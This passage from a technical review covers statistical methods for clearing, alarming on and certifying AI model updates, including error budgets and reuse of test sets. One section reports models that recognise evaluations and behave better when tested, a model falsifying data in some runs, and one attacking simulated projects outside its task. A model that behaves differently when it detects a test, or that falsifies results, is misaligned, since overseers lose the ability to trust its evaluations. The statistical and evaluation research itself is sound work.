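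Checking more parts of a model's behaviour can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated updates that made one group of inputs worse by slightly more than the tolerance. They scored each update separately on up to 32 groups, with 512 examples in each. The no-detected-harm rule released the update in 92.7% of trials with a single group and in 99.7% with 32. Limiting false alarms across 32 tests requires a stricter significance level for each, which makes each test less likely to detect harm.

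The non-inferiority rule released the harmful update in 2.9% and 2.6% of trials. Because the rule requires every group to pass, it doesn't need a stricter significance level. A harmful update exceeds the tolerance in at least one group, so it can be released only if that group's test wrongly passes it.

This protection requires a lot of data. When the researchers tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and an allowed decline of three percentage points, every proposed update failed, including some that raised average accuracy. Their bound has a margin of √(2 ln(1/α)/n), which is about 0.41 for 36 images, so an update could pass only if its observed accuracy rose by about 38 points on every digit. If the old and new models scored the same, showing that accuracy had not fallen by more than three points would take about 6,700 images per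 digit. Exact tests or betting tests need fewer, but no method can verify such a tight tolerance with a few dozen images.

### Why clearance does not carry over to the next checkpoint

A clearance applies to only one set of weights. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some models misaligned within a few training steps, so a result from one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next unless something else limits how much the model has changed.

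The evaluators also cannot carry wealth from one checkpoint to the next in a clearance test. An alarm test can do this because one bad checkpoint is enough to make its null hypothesis false. If a clearance test did the same, its null hypothesis would be that every checkpoint is at or above the limit, which a single good checkpoint would make false. The evaluators could then clear an unsafe tenth checkpoint because the first nine were safe. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own clearance test, starting from a wealth of 1.

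Every such test is another chance to clear an unsafe checkpoint by mistake. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer with 100 candidate models, all slightly too harmful, who tests each at the 5% level and releases any that passes. A harmful model was released in 97.5% of trials. This fell to 3.0% when the developer divided the 5% equally among the candidates.

If the number of attempts is not capped, the developer can use the same shrinking levels as for alarms and run attempt k at α/(k(k + 1)). The probability of ever clearing an unacceptable checkpoint then stays below α. With a limit of 1% and the boldest bet, the number of passes in a row required grows slowly, from 368 at the first attempt to 766 at the tenth and 1,216 at the hundredth. Only attempts at clearance use up part of α, so a developer can save it for checkpoints that may be released.

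### Continual validation

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies such a budget to AI agents that analyse data and keep changing. An agent might decide whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body as a reference drug does, or whether a new feature of a shopping app raises sales. A failure is a false positive, and the allowed failure rate is 5%. A developer, or the agent itself, may propose any number of updates. Each update goes through the following steps.

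1. The validator freezes the new version.
2. It simulates new datasets in which the correct conclusion is negative, under a range of conditions such as different sample sizes and dropout rates.
3. It runs the new version on these datasets, together with a standard analysis whose error rate is known to be low. The comparison reduces the number of simulations needed.
4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's failure rate under each condition.
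5. It deploys the version only if every bound is at most 4.52%, and otherwise keeps the old version. The proposer learns the decision.

The probability of ever deploying a version with a failure rate above 4.52% in the simulated conditions is at most 0.5%. Of this, 0.1% covers possible errors in the standard analysis, and the other 0.4% is divided among the updates. Update r gets a share of 6/(π²r²), and these shares add up to 1 over an infinite sequence of updates. The first update's bound is allowed about a 0.24% chance of being wrong, and the tenth's about 0.0024%. Allowing for the 0.5% chance of a bad version, the failure probability of each later decision is at most 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005, which is just under 5%.

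In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran every deployment rule 20 times. The table shows how often a run deployed at least one version with a failure rate above 5%.

| Deployment rule | Drug studies | Product experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy every update | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if the agent detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
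| Test every update on the same simulated datasets | 20% | 0% |
| Choose only among settings validated at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Failure rates reached 0.098 in the drug studies and 0.183 in the product experiments without validation, but were at most 0.045 and 0.044 with continual validation. The agents still improved, reaching 82% and 96% of the statistical power they would have had if the developer had known each version's true failure rate. Choosing only among settings validated at the start was just as safe but reached 52% and 80% of that power.

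In one run, Claude proposed checking the results of a product experiment every day, which raised the failure rate to 0.17. The validator rejected this, so Claude devised a rule that allowed an early launch only for very small p-values and adjusted the final threshold to compensate. The validator was only slightly too strict. Of the 30 updates it rejected in the product experiments, 28 actually had failure rates above 4.52%, and the other two were just below it.

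These results depend on new test data being easy to produce. The validator could simulate as many studies as it needed, and ordinary code calculated the decisions, so most of the testing required no calls to a language model. New safety items take more work to write and score. The guarantee also covers only the simulated conditions. In other conditions, the deployed versions exceeded 5% in at most 24 of 690 cases, and the highest rate was 5.8%.

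Within each round, the validator must finish all its simulations before it decides, because its bounds are valid for only one look at the results. Sun and colleagues note that the framework works with any valid upper confidence bound, so a confidence sequence could replace these bounds and let a round stop early.

### Certifying an update from its disagreements

If an earlier checkpoint has already been shown to fail well below the safety limit, it may take less testing to show that its successor is not much worse than to test the successor against the limit directly. For example, suppose the limit is 1%. If the old checkpoint fails less than 0.5% of items and the new one's failure rate is at most 0.5 percentage points higher, the new one is below the limit. The probability of wrongly reaching this conclusion is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two claims. If the old checkpoint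 has not been shown to be below the limit, the comparison can't show that the new one is, since both may be unsafe.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes DISCERN, an anytime-valid method for this comparison. It relies on the fact that two models that give the same answer are both right or both wrong. Any difference between their failure rates must therefore come from inputs on which they disagree, and can't exceed the disagreement rate. An auditor can observe disagreements without knowing the correct answers.

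The auditor runs both models on the same stream of inputs and keeps a confidence sequence for the disagreement rate. If the upper end of the sequence falls below the tolerance ε, the auditor certifies the update without any human labels. This is again a clearance test, but it counts disagreements instead of failures.

If the models disagree too often for that, the auditor asks people to label a random sample of the disagreements. Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased. The auditor certifies the update when a confidence sequence for the difference in failure rates lies entirely below ε, and raises an alarm when it lies entirely above zero. An AI judge may help choose which disagreements to label, and a bad judge wastes labels without affecting the guarantee. But the choice must not depend on the label itself, as it does when a team labels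 an answer because a user complained about it.

Balachandran tested the method on 715 pairs of classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. On the classifiers, the 95% confidence sequence excluded the true difference in one of 4,290 streams. The method detected 651 of 660 declines of at least two percentage points within 5,000 inputs, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 streams where the update was no worse. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. For the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the auditor labelled every input.

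An error budget can again cover an unlimited sequence of updates, so that with high probability no verdict is ever false. But small declines can add up even when every verdict is correct. If the test allows a drop of just under one point per update, ten updates could all pass and together lower the score by almost ten points. Balachandran writes that the error budget rules out such a gradual decline, but it only guards against false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or setting a limit on the total decline.

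The method requires that identical answers always get identical scores. This excludes measures that depend on a model's stated confidence, although an extension covers some of them. It also excludes open-ended replies that a judge rates. Two versions of a chatbot rarely write the same reply, so nearly every input would count as a disagreement. The guarantee also assumes a stable mix of inputs. When Balachandran made the mix change in sudden bursts, the confidence sequence missed the moving average difference in 15.9% of streams.

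Updates meant to change a model's behaviour can't get the certificate without labels. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) gives the example of a medical update whose intended changes alone affected 4.1% of all inputs. Even labels would not have revealed everything, since outside medicine the model's accuracy rose by 1.1 points while 9.9% of its decisions changed.

Their alternative is for the developer to declare before training which inputs the update should affect, and then to test whether decisions on all other inputs stay the same. Some updates passed with a tolerance of 5% after a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled inputs, but none passed in open-ended chat. There, just processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21% of the unchanged model's replies.

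### Improved, worsened or negligible

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update has improved accuracy by more than a tolerance ε, worsened it by more than ε, or changed it by at most ε. For each prompt in a fixed pool, the outcome is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome θ is the change in accuracy. SOLD runs four betting tests on the same labels.

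| Null hypothesis | What its rejection supports |
|---|---|
| θ ≤ ε | improved |
| θ ≥ −ε | worsened |
| θ ≥ ε | negligible, if the test below also rejects |
| θ ≤ −ε | negligible, if the test above also rejects |

Each test rejects its null hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level. Whatever the true value of θ, a decision can be wrong only if a test rejects one of two true null hypotheses. Each of these rejections has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability of a wrong decision is at most 5%.

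An AI judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and human labels correct its predictions. SOLD labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall short of the judge's prediction. A more common approach is to label mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure, which gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels but forces the bettor to keep every stake small. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, that prompt is rarely chosen, and its label gets a large weight when it is. A label of −1 would then cause an enormous loss, and the stakes have to be small enough to survive it even if it never happens.

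Zhou and colleagues replayed the method on two datasets with known answers. On EVOUNA, which contains human verdicts on the answers of five question-answering systems, the other methods needed between 1.28 and 2.75 times as many labels on average as this one. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, they needed between 1.36 and 9.47 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs.

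DISCERN needed 2.59 and 6.65 times as many labels as SOLD, but Zhou and colleagues labelled every disagreement that DISCERN drew. Part of the gap may come from this choice, because in Balachandran's own tests, labelling only a sample of the disagreements roughly halved the number of labels needed.

SOLD saves little when the true change is close to the tolerance. In the EVOUNA cases where the update was a real improvement, the gain exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, and labelling every prompt that could affect the verdict would have taken only 1.94 times as many labels. An overconfident judge can also double the number of labels unless the method recalibrates it during the test. The verdict applies to the average over one pool of prompts, so a safety evaluation could return "negligible" even if new dangerous failures had replaced an equal number of old ones.

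### When the model recognises the test

All these guarantees concern the model's behaviour on test items. Suppose a model would fail 5% of comparable tasks in real use, but recognises 90% of test items as tests and passes all of those. Its failure rate in the test is 0.5%, so a well-chosen clearance test with a limit of 1% will eventually clear it. Testing more items makes this mistake more likely, and no stopping rule can prevent it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses the term "evaluation differential" for the difference between how a model behaves on tasks it recognises as tests and how it behaves on the same tasks in conditions like those of real use.

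Developers have reported for some time that their models notice tests. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Anthropic says it withheld the full results of tests that tempt a model into blackmail and other crimes. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it. Published figures can miss unexpressed awareness because developers' reports typically count only the cases where a model mentions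 the test in its written reasoning, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a near-final version of the model a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. This result would pass almost any statistical test against a limit of 1%, and the cautious clearance bet would have turned a wealth of 1 into about 10^23. But across all of Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

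Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no consequences. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra attack simulated open-source projects outside its assigned task. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the model's actions.

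Realistic tests reduce the problem. The institute's own *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If the tasks are the same as in real use, a model that finds them suspicious will probably do so in real use too, so the results still represent its behaviour there. Clues in the environment, such as a tool that responds oddly, exist only in the test.

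OpenAI tried to remove such clues by replaying 54,218 real internal coding tasks with simulated tools. When a judge model had to pick the real recording from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from a mix of models.

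## What goes wrong when every checkpoint answers the same questions?

The alarm tests described so far draw new items for every checkpoint. Developers have good reasons to reuse the same questions, since safety items take work to write and score, and a fixed set makes successive scores easier to compare. But if every checkpoint answers the same questions, a betting test that carries its wealth from one checkpoint to the next loses its guarantee, even if nobody who trains the model sees a result.

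### Betting twice on one coin toss

A bettor stakes everything on a toss of a fair coin. The resulting e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its expectation is 1. With two separate tosses, the product is 4 with a probability of one quarter and 0 otherwise, and the expectation is still 1. But if the second result is only the first one read out again, the product is 4 or 0 with equal probability, and its expectation is 2. After K readings of the same toss, the expectation is

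½ × 2^K = 2^(K−1)

Ten readings give 512, although there was only one toss.

The same thing happens when checkpoints that hardly differ answer the same items repeatedly. In the running example, the limit is 2%, a failure triples the wealth and a pass multiplies it by 0.959. Suppose twenty checkpoints all answer the same 100 items, the true failure rate is exactly 2%, and the answers never change. If the model fails four of the items, each checkpoint multiplies the wealth by about 1.48, and the wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 20 at the eighth checkpoint. A random set of 100 items contains four or more such failures about 14% of the time, so the probability of a false alarm is about 14% instead of at most 5%. With a set of 50 items, it is about 26%.

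An acceptable checkpoint's probability of failing the next item, given the record, must not exceed the limit. But when an item is reused, the record contains the previous checkpoint's answer to it. If that checkpoint failed item 17 and the model has barely changed since, the probability of another failure is close to 100%, and a bet on failure at odds of 49 to 1 is almost certain to win. Evaluators can't avoid this by ignoring the results for individual items, because their wealth already depends on those results.

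Real checkpoints do change, so the dependence is weaker than in this example. But nobody knows how much weaker, so the evaluators can't calculate fair odds.

### What still works if training ignores the results

If the results have not influenced training, the test of each checkpoint is still fair on its own. The evaluators can open a separate account for each checkpoint with a starting wealth of 1, and the final wealth E_k is an e-value. They then have to combine these e-values without assuming independence.

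A union bound does this. With at most twenty checkpoints, each account gets a twentieth of the 5% and raises an alarm at 400.

Averaging also works, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations however strongly the terms depend on each other. The average of two readings of the same coin toss is 2 or 0, with expectation 1. To check the average after each checkpoint, the evaluators fix weights w_k in advance that add up to at most 1 and keep a running total of w_k × E_k. This total never falls, and its expectation never exceeds 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Dividing by the number of checkpoints so far would not be safe, because the evaluators could stop when an early average happened to be high.

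With twenty equal weights, the total reaches 20 if one account ends at 400 or if ten accounts end at 40 each. Averaging therefore catches everything the union bound does, provided that the evaluators close an account when it reaches 400, and it can catch more. Averaging is still much weaker than multiplication. If ten bad checkpoints each turn 1 into 15 on the same items, the total is 7.5, whereas two such checkpoints in a row on new items would multiply the wealth by 225.

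### When the checkpoint depends on the test set

In practice, developers respond to test results, and test items can leak into the training data. In either case, the checkpoint depends on the test set, and even a single account that starts at 1 is no longer valid.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) list the independence of models and test data as the first condition for generalising from a benchmark score. They add that developing a model in response to earlier scores does not always invalidate the inference, but can make the margin of error much wider.

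The resulting error usually makes a model look safer than it is. If developers keep the changes that reduce failures on one set of items, they select for good behaviour on those specific items. An alarm test then misses real problems, and a clearance test may pass an unsafe model. The opposite can happen in tests of dangerous capabilities. A model looks more capable than it is on new hacking tasks if evaluators adjust their prompts until it solves a fixed set, or if solutions to that set leak into the training data.

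Very little feedback is enough to inflate scores on a reused test. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and someone submits 400 sets of random answers, learning only whether each set got more than half right. They flip every answer in the sets that didn't, then take a majority vote on each question. The vote will be right on about 69% of the test questions, but the same procedure will be right on only half of new questions.

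Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, which protects a hidden test set by limiting how much each answer reveals about individual items. That year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt also proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that updates its best score only when a submission beats it by a clear margin. The size of the test set the Ladder needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would if nobody had adapted to the results.

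*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly react to convincing improvements, much as if they were using the Ladder.

Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria. With one overall score, only a new record changes the feedback. With many criteria, far more submissions can be the best under some weighting of the criteria, and each of them reveals something about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is of the order of log k, the test set must grow with √k in the worst case. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log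 k and multiplies √k by ten.

They also attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting programs that send each question to one of two models at random, then combining these programs by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final program came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. The rate was 49% when the leaderboard showed only new records in a single score. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, far more than a training run has checkpoints, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. A safety evaluation that reports separate scores for many kinds of harm gives the more detailed feedback used in the first case.

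### Anytime validity does not cover reuse

A self-improving agent repeatedly proposes changes to its own prompt or code and keeps those that raise its score on the same small set of questions. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a betting test. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that exactly one version gets right. A win for the new version multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the change if the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

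The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, mainly on school mathematics, and reused the same 40 questions. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly, the usual rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run on average. An audit on new questions found that 72 to 100% of these changes brought no improvement. With PACE, agents adopted fewer than one change per run. When the experiment included one large real improvement, they adopted only that change.

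The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tries 100 useless changes will adopt up to five of them on average. The guarantee also assumes that each candidate is fixed before its test begins. But in later rounds, the agent has already responded to results on the same 40 questions, so a useless change may win more than half of the items that count.

ZayxShawn argues that the loop needs an anytime-valid test because it looks at the same data an unlimited number of times. This confuses repeated testing with reusing data. An anytime-valid test allows any number of looks as new results arrive, but it doesn't correct for reusing old results. The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not cover the effect of reuse across rounds and treats this as an empirical matter.

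### Counting possible histories

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present a method called REUSE that does cover it. It works as follows.

1. Before the search begins, the evaluators draw a fixed test set, independently of the starting system and of all the data that developers will use.
2. In each round, a proposer, such as a language model, offers K modified versions of the current system.
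3. The evaluators compare each version with the current system on the items where exactly one of the two succeeds. A version that is no better wins each of these items with a probability of at most one half, so coin-toss probabilities give a valid p-value.
4. If at least one version has a small enough p-value, the best-scoring of these replaces the current system. Sun and colleagues call this a promotion.
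5. The proposer learns which version won promotion, if any, and nothing else about the test set.

Suppose we fix the proposer's random choices and its development data. The test set can then influence the next versions only through the list of past decisions. For any possible list, we could in principle work out, without looking at the test set, which versions the proposer would offer next. Comparing those versions on the test set is therefore an ordinary valid test. Nobody knows beforehand which list will occur, so the evaluators divide their error budget among all possible lists.

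If there have been p promotions in the first t − 1 rounds, they may have happened in any p of those rounds, and each one selected one of K versions. That makes C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories. In round t, each comparison gets the level

δ = α × w_t × v_p / (C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1))

with w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). The extra factor of K covers the K versions in the current round. Added up over all rounds, histories and versions, these levels come to at most α. This bounds the probability that any promotion in the whole run is not a real improvement.

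With K = 8 and α = 5%, the level in the first round is about 0.16%. In the tenth round after two promotions, there are 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories, and the level is about two in a billion. A test can still reach such a small level, because the p-value can halve with each further item won. The experiment below uses half of each level for the promotion test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With that split, a version that wins every item that counts needs 11 wins in the first round and 30 in the tenth.

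Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of threshold rules, a proposer who hears only the decisions can force a false promotion with near certainty if the threshold rises too slowly with the number of promotions. Their construction uses graded scores, so the result may not hold for every pass/fail test.

In the experiment, a small language model tried for 200 rounds to improve a program that classifies forest cover from map data (the Covertype dataset). The researchers repeated each run 30 times and judged every promotion on 50,000 held-out examples. The table gives the average final gain in accuracy, in percentage points, and the promotions that brought no improvement.

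| Promotion rule | Gain, 2,000 test items | False promotions | Gain, 10,000 test items | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring version | 7.04 | 75 of about 390 | 7.19 | 71 of about 426 |
| Test each version at 5%, similar to PACE | 6.45 | 4 of about 192 | 7.23 | 3 of about 243 |
| Divide 5% equally among all comparisons | 2.35 | 0 of about 39 | 6.90 | 0 of about 195 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of about 96 | 7.19 | 0 of about 177 |

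Dividing the 5% equally also prevented false promotions, although this rule ignores the effect of adapting to the test set. So the experiment does not show that counting histories was necessary. It also does not isolate the effect of the promotion rule, because with REUSE the proposer did not see test scores and could improve a draft on development data before submitting it, an option the other methods lacked.

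### If developers hear only "no alarm"

The formula becomes much simpler if the evaluators report only whether there is an alarm and training stops at the first one. A run that reaches checkpoint 15 must have had fourteen reports of "no alarm". Only one history is possible, so the count in the formula is 1 and the large divisor disappears. The evaluators also don't need to reserve any of α for histories with earlier alarms. Checkpoint t gets the level α/(t(t+1)), the same as with new items and a restart at each checkpoint.

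To prove this, we can compare the real training run with an imaginary copy that has the same random choices, but whose developers are told "no alarm" after every test, whatever the result. The test items don't influence this copy, so each of its checkpoints gets a valid test. The real run is identical to the copy until the first alarm, when the real run ends. Any false alarm in the real run is thus also a false alarm in the copy, where a union bound or a weighted average keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α.

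With at most twenty checkpoints and equal shares, the threshold is 400. A fixed set of 500 items then has about a 90% chance of catching any given checkpoint that fails 6% of items. The same argument applies to a clearance test if developers are told only "not cleared" and stop at the first clearance.

Evaluators have to keep scores, transcripts and the current wealth secret from the developers, along with how long a test took if it can stop early. If a worrying result leads the evaluators to ask for an extra checkpoint, the developers can infer something about the result from the request. A company that judges risk partly from the trend across checkpoints, as Anthropic does, needs a second set of items for that purpose. Developers may use that set freely, provided it is independent of the sealed one.

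Many developers will want to repair the model after an alarm and continue training. If they learn nothing about the test set except when alarms occurred, the evaluators can correct for this by counting the possible alarm histories. At the twentieth checkpoint, a single earlier alarm could have come at any of the nineteen previous checkpoints. If the evaluators also split their error budget equally between runs with no earlier alarm and runs with one, the threshold rises by a factor of 38 (19 × 2). Reaching the higher threshold takes about 136 more items at a failure rate of 6%.

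### Assuming that the bias is small

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, a method for self-improving agents that allows much richer feedback. The agent may see cases it failed in earlier rounds, and it tests its next update on random draws from the same pool.

TRUST keeps a record across rounds and a more detailed one within each round:

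F_{t−1} ⊆ F_t^pre ⊆ H_{t,1} ⊆ … ⊆ H_{t,n} ⊆ F_t

F_{t−1} contains everything from the completed rounds. F_t^pre adds the new update and the level of its test. The agent must fix both before the round's first item. H_{t,i} adds the results of the first i items, and F_t adds the decision. Each bet may use everything recorded before its item, and the evaluators may stop within a round or end the run early.

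These nested records keep the bets predictable but do not remove the advantage that an update has on items that helped to produce it. TRUST corrects for this by making the odds less favourable to the bettor. In the main experiments, the null hypothesis was that the update lowers the average score by at least 10 percentage points. After rescaling, so that 0.5 means no change, this corresponds to an average of at most 0.45. TRUST raises this boundary to

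0.45 + ζβ

where ζ is the probability that the next item has already served in an earlier test, and β is the assumed size of the bias. The record determines ζ exactly. With β = 0.01, the boundary rises to 0.455 when half of the remaining items are old, and to 0.46 when all of them are.

The proof needs β to be large enough. At every draw and given the whole record, an update that is truly at least 10 points worse must still look at least 8 points worse, on average, on the old items. An agent that stores the answers to earlier questions in its memory could easily violate this condition. Gao and colleagues do not say how to determine β from data. The old items alone can't show the bias, because a good result on them may come from either real quality or adaptation. Evaluators would have to compare the results with those on new items, and if they had enough new items, they would not need the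 correction.

TRUST's guarantee is also weaker than a limit on the chance of any error, because it only bounds the expected share of adopted updates that are unacceptably worse. The experiments set this bound at 30%. This guarantee may suit an agent that can undo a bad update, but it's a poor fit for a safety limit that no checkpoint should exceed.

Across three benchmarks and two models, the share of adopted updates that brought no improvement averaged 2.8% with TRUST, 1.1% with PACE and 45.6% with the usual rule. The final gain averaged 24.8 percentage points with TRUST, 22.4 with PACE and 23.6 with the usual rule. In the one setting where the researchers varied β, the share of updates without improvement was 23% with no correction, 10% at β = 0.01 and zero at 0.03, but each figure comes from only five runs.

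### New draws from an old pool

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system may use any information to propose a change. It then freezes the new version and tests it on fresh observations, with a significance level drawn from an error budget for the whole run. If each test is valid given the entire history, the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement stays within that budget.

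Evaluators can get independent observations from items they have used before. Suppose they have a fixed pool of 50,000 images and freeze the new version before drawing images from the pool at random, with replacement. The results are then independent draws from the version's performance on that pool, whatever earlier tests have revealed. This makes the test valid, but only for the claim that the new version is better on the pool. A version that had memorised all 50,000 answers would correctly pass, even though it might be no better on new images.

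Wu and colleagues tried this with an image classifier, using 25,000 draws per test. In the first test, the new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the system adopted the change. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher on development data, but it won 401 draws and lost 405 in the test, so the system kept the version it had.

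Strict budgets make small improvements hard to detect. In a simulation with up to 512 observations per test, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level left for the tenth attempt. No test could have exceeded 14.6% at that level with the same amount of data. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, two tests modelled on an earlier version of this method accepted only three updates across all runs.

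Wu and colleagues point out that a budget also can't fix contaminated test data or a flawed evaluator. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on their method for agents that produce their own training data and tests, but leaves open whether the guarantees hold in that setting.

### The price of feedback

Using new items for each checkpoint avoids all these problems. Developers can see every result, and testers can multiply the evidence from successive checkpoints. This requires a steady supply of items from the same declared distribution. If a later batch is harder than the first, an acceptable checkpoint may fail more than 2% of it, and the odds are no longer fair.

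REUSE's counting argument gives a rough estimate of how many items intermediate arrangements need. The table assumes a run that has at most twenty checkpoints and halts at the first alarm, with a total false-alarm probability of 5%. Each design has about a 90% chance of detecting any given checkpoint that fails 6% of items when the limit is 2%.

| What developers learn after each checkpoint | Items to write | Answers to collect |
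|---|---|---|
| Only that there is no alarm | 500 | 10,000 |
| Also which of five bands the score falls in | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Also the exact number of failures | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Everything, with new items each time | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first three designs reuse one set of items. More detailed feedback allows more possible histories, so the set has to be larger, and every checkpoint has to answer all of it. Reporting exact scores requires writing half as many items as using new ones, but collecting ten times as many answers. This is worthwhile if an expert has to write each item and a program can score the answers, but not if each answer is an agent's attempt at a task that takes hours.

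If developers see which items the model failed, the counting argument gives no usable threshold, however large the test set is, because each added item increases the number of possible histories faster than it adds evidence. Evaluators should therefore retire an item from the sealed test as soon as developers see its result. Developers can still use it to diagnose and repair the model, which is when they most need to see individual failures.

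## What if the questions within one evaluation are not independent?

Results within one evaluation can be dependent even when every checkpoint gets new items. A set of 120 questions may include five versions of the same question, or a grader may repeat one mistake across many answers. An alarm test is valid only if the conditional mean (the expected score of the next item given the record so far) stays within the limit whenever the null hypothesis is true. Whether it does depends on what is random in the evaluation and what the evaluators want to claim.

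### What is random in a fixed benchmark?

Suppose evaluators run a checkpoint on a stored list of 500 items, always in the same order. Nobody drew these items at random, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. Language models usually choose each word at random from several likely ones, so a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. The results can support a claim about the checkpoint's average failure rate on these 500 items, but not about a wider population of tasks.

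In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of target "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, explains that the two need different methods to quantify their uncertainty. The running example targets a population, as does *CELEUS* (2026), a sequential method that requires the model to be fixed before the items are drawn.

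A limit on the benchmark average doesn't limit the failure rate on each item, so the order of the items matters. Suppose the ten hardest items come first. The checkpoint fails each of them half the time and each of the other 490 about 1% of the time, for an average of exactly 2%. In the running example, three failures within the first ten items trigger the alarm. This happens about 95% of the time, even though the checkpoint is within the limit, because the conditional mean on those early items is 50% rather than 2%.

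One remedy is to check the wealth only after complete runs. If the stake is the same for every item and the model's answers are independent, the expected wealth at the end of a run is at most 1, for the same reason that fixed stakes work for a running average. The evaluators can then run the benchmark again with new samples and carry the wealth over. The other remedy is to shuffle the items.

### Drawing from a finite pool

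Shuffling turns the evaluation into random sampling without replacement. Suppose a pool has N items and the null hypothesis is that the checkpoint fails at most N·m of them. After t − 1 draws with S_{t−1} failures, at most N·m − S_{t−1} failing items remain among the N − (t − 1) undrawn ones. Each of these is equally likely to come next, so the conditional mean is at most

m_t = (N·m − S_{t−1}) / (N − (t − 1))

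*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls this the putative mean. In the earlier pool with 10 failing items out of 500, it falls from 2% to 0.5% after 8 failures in 120 draws. It rises during long runs of passes, so evaluators who kept the odds at 49 to 1 could profit by betting only during those runs. To prevent this, evaluators replace m with the putative mean m_t and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(x − m_t).

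The changing odds also make failures stronger evidence. After 8 failures in 120 items, a bet that 30 of the 500 items are failures has a wealth of about 640, compared with 62 at fixed odds. An eleventh failure would disprove the null hypothesis, which allows only ten.

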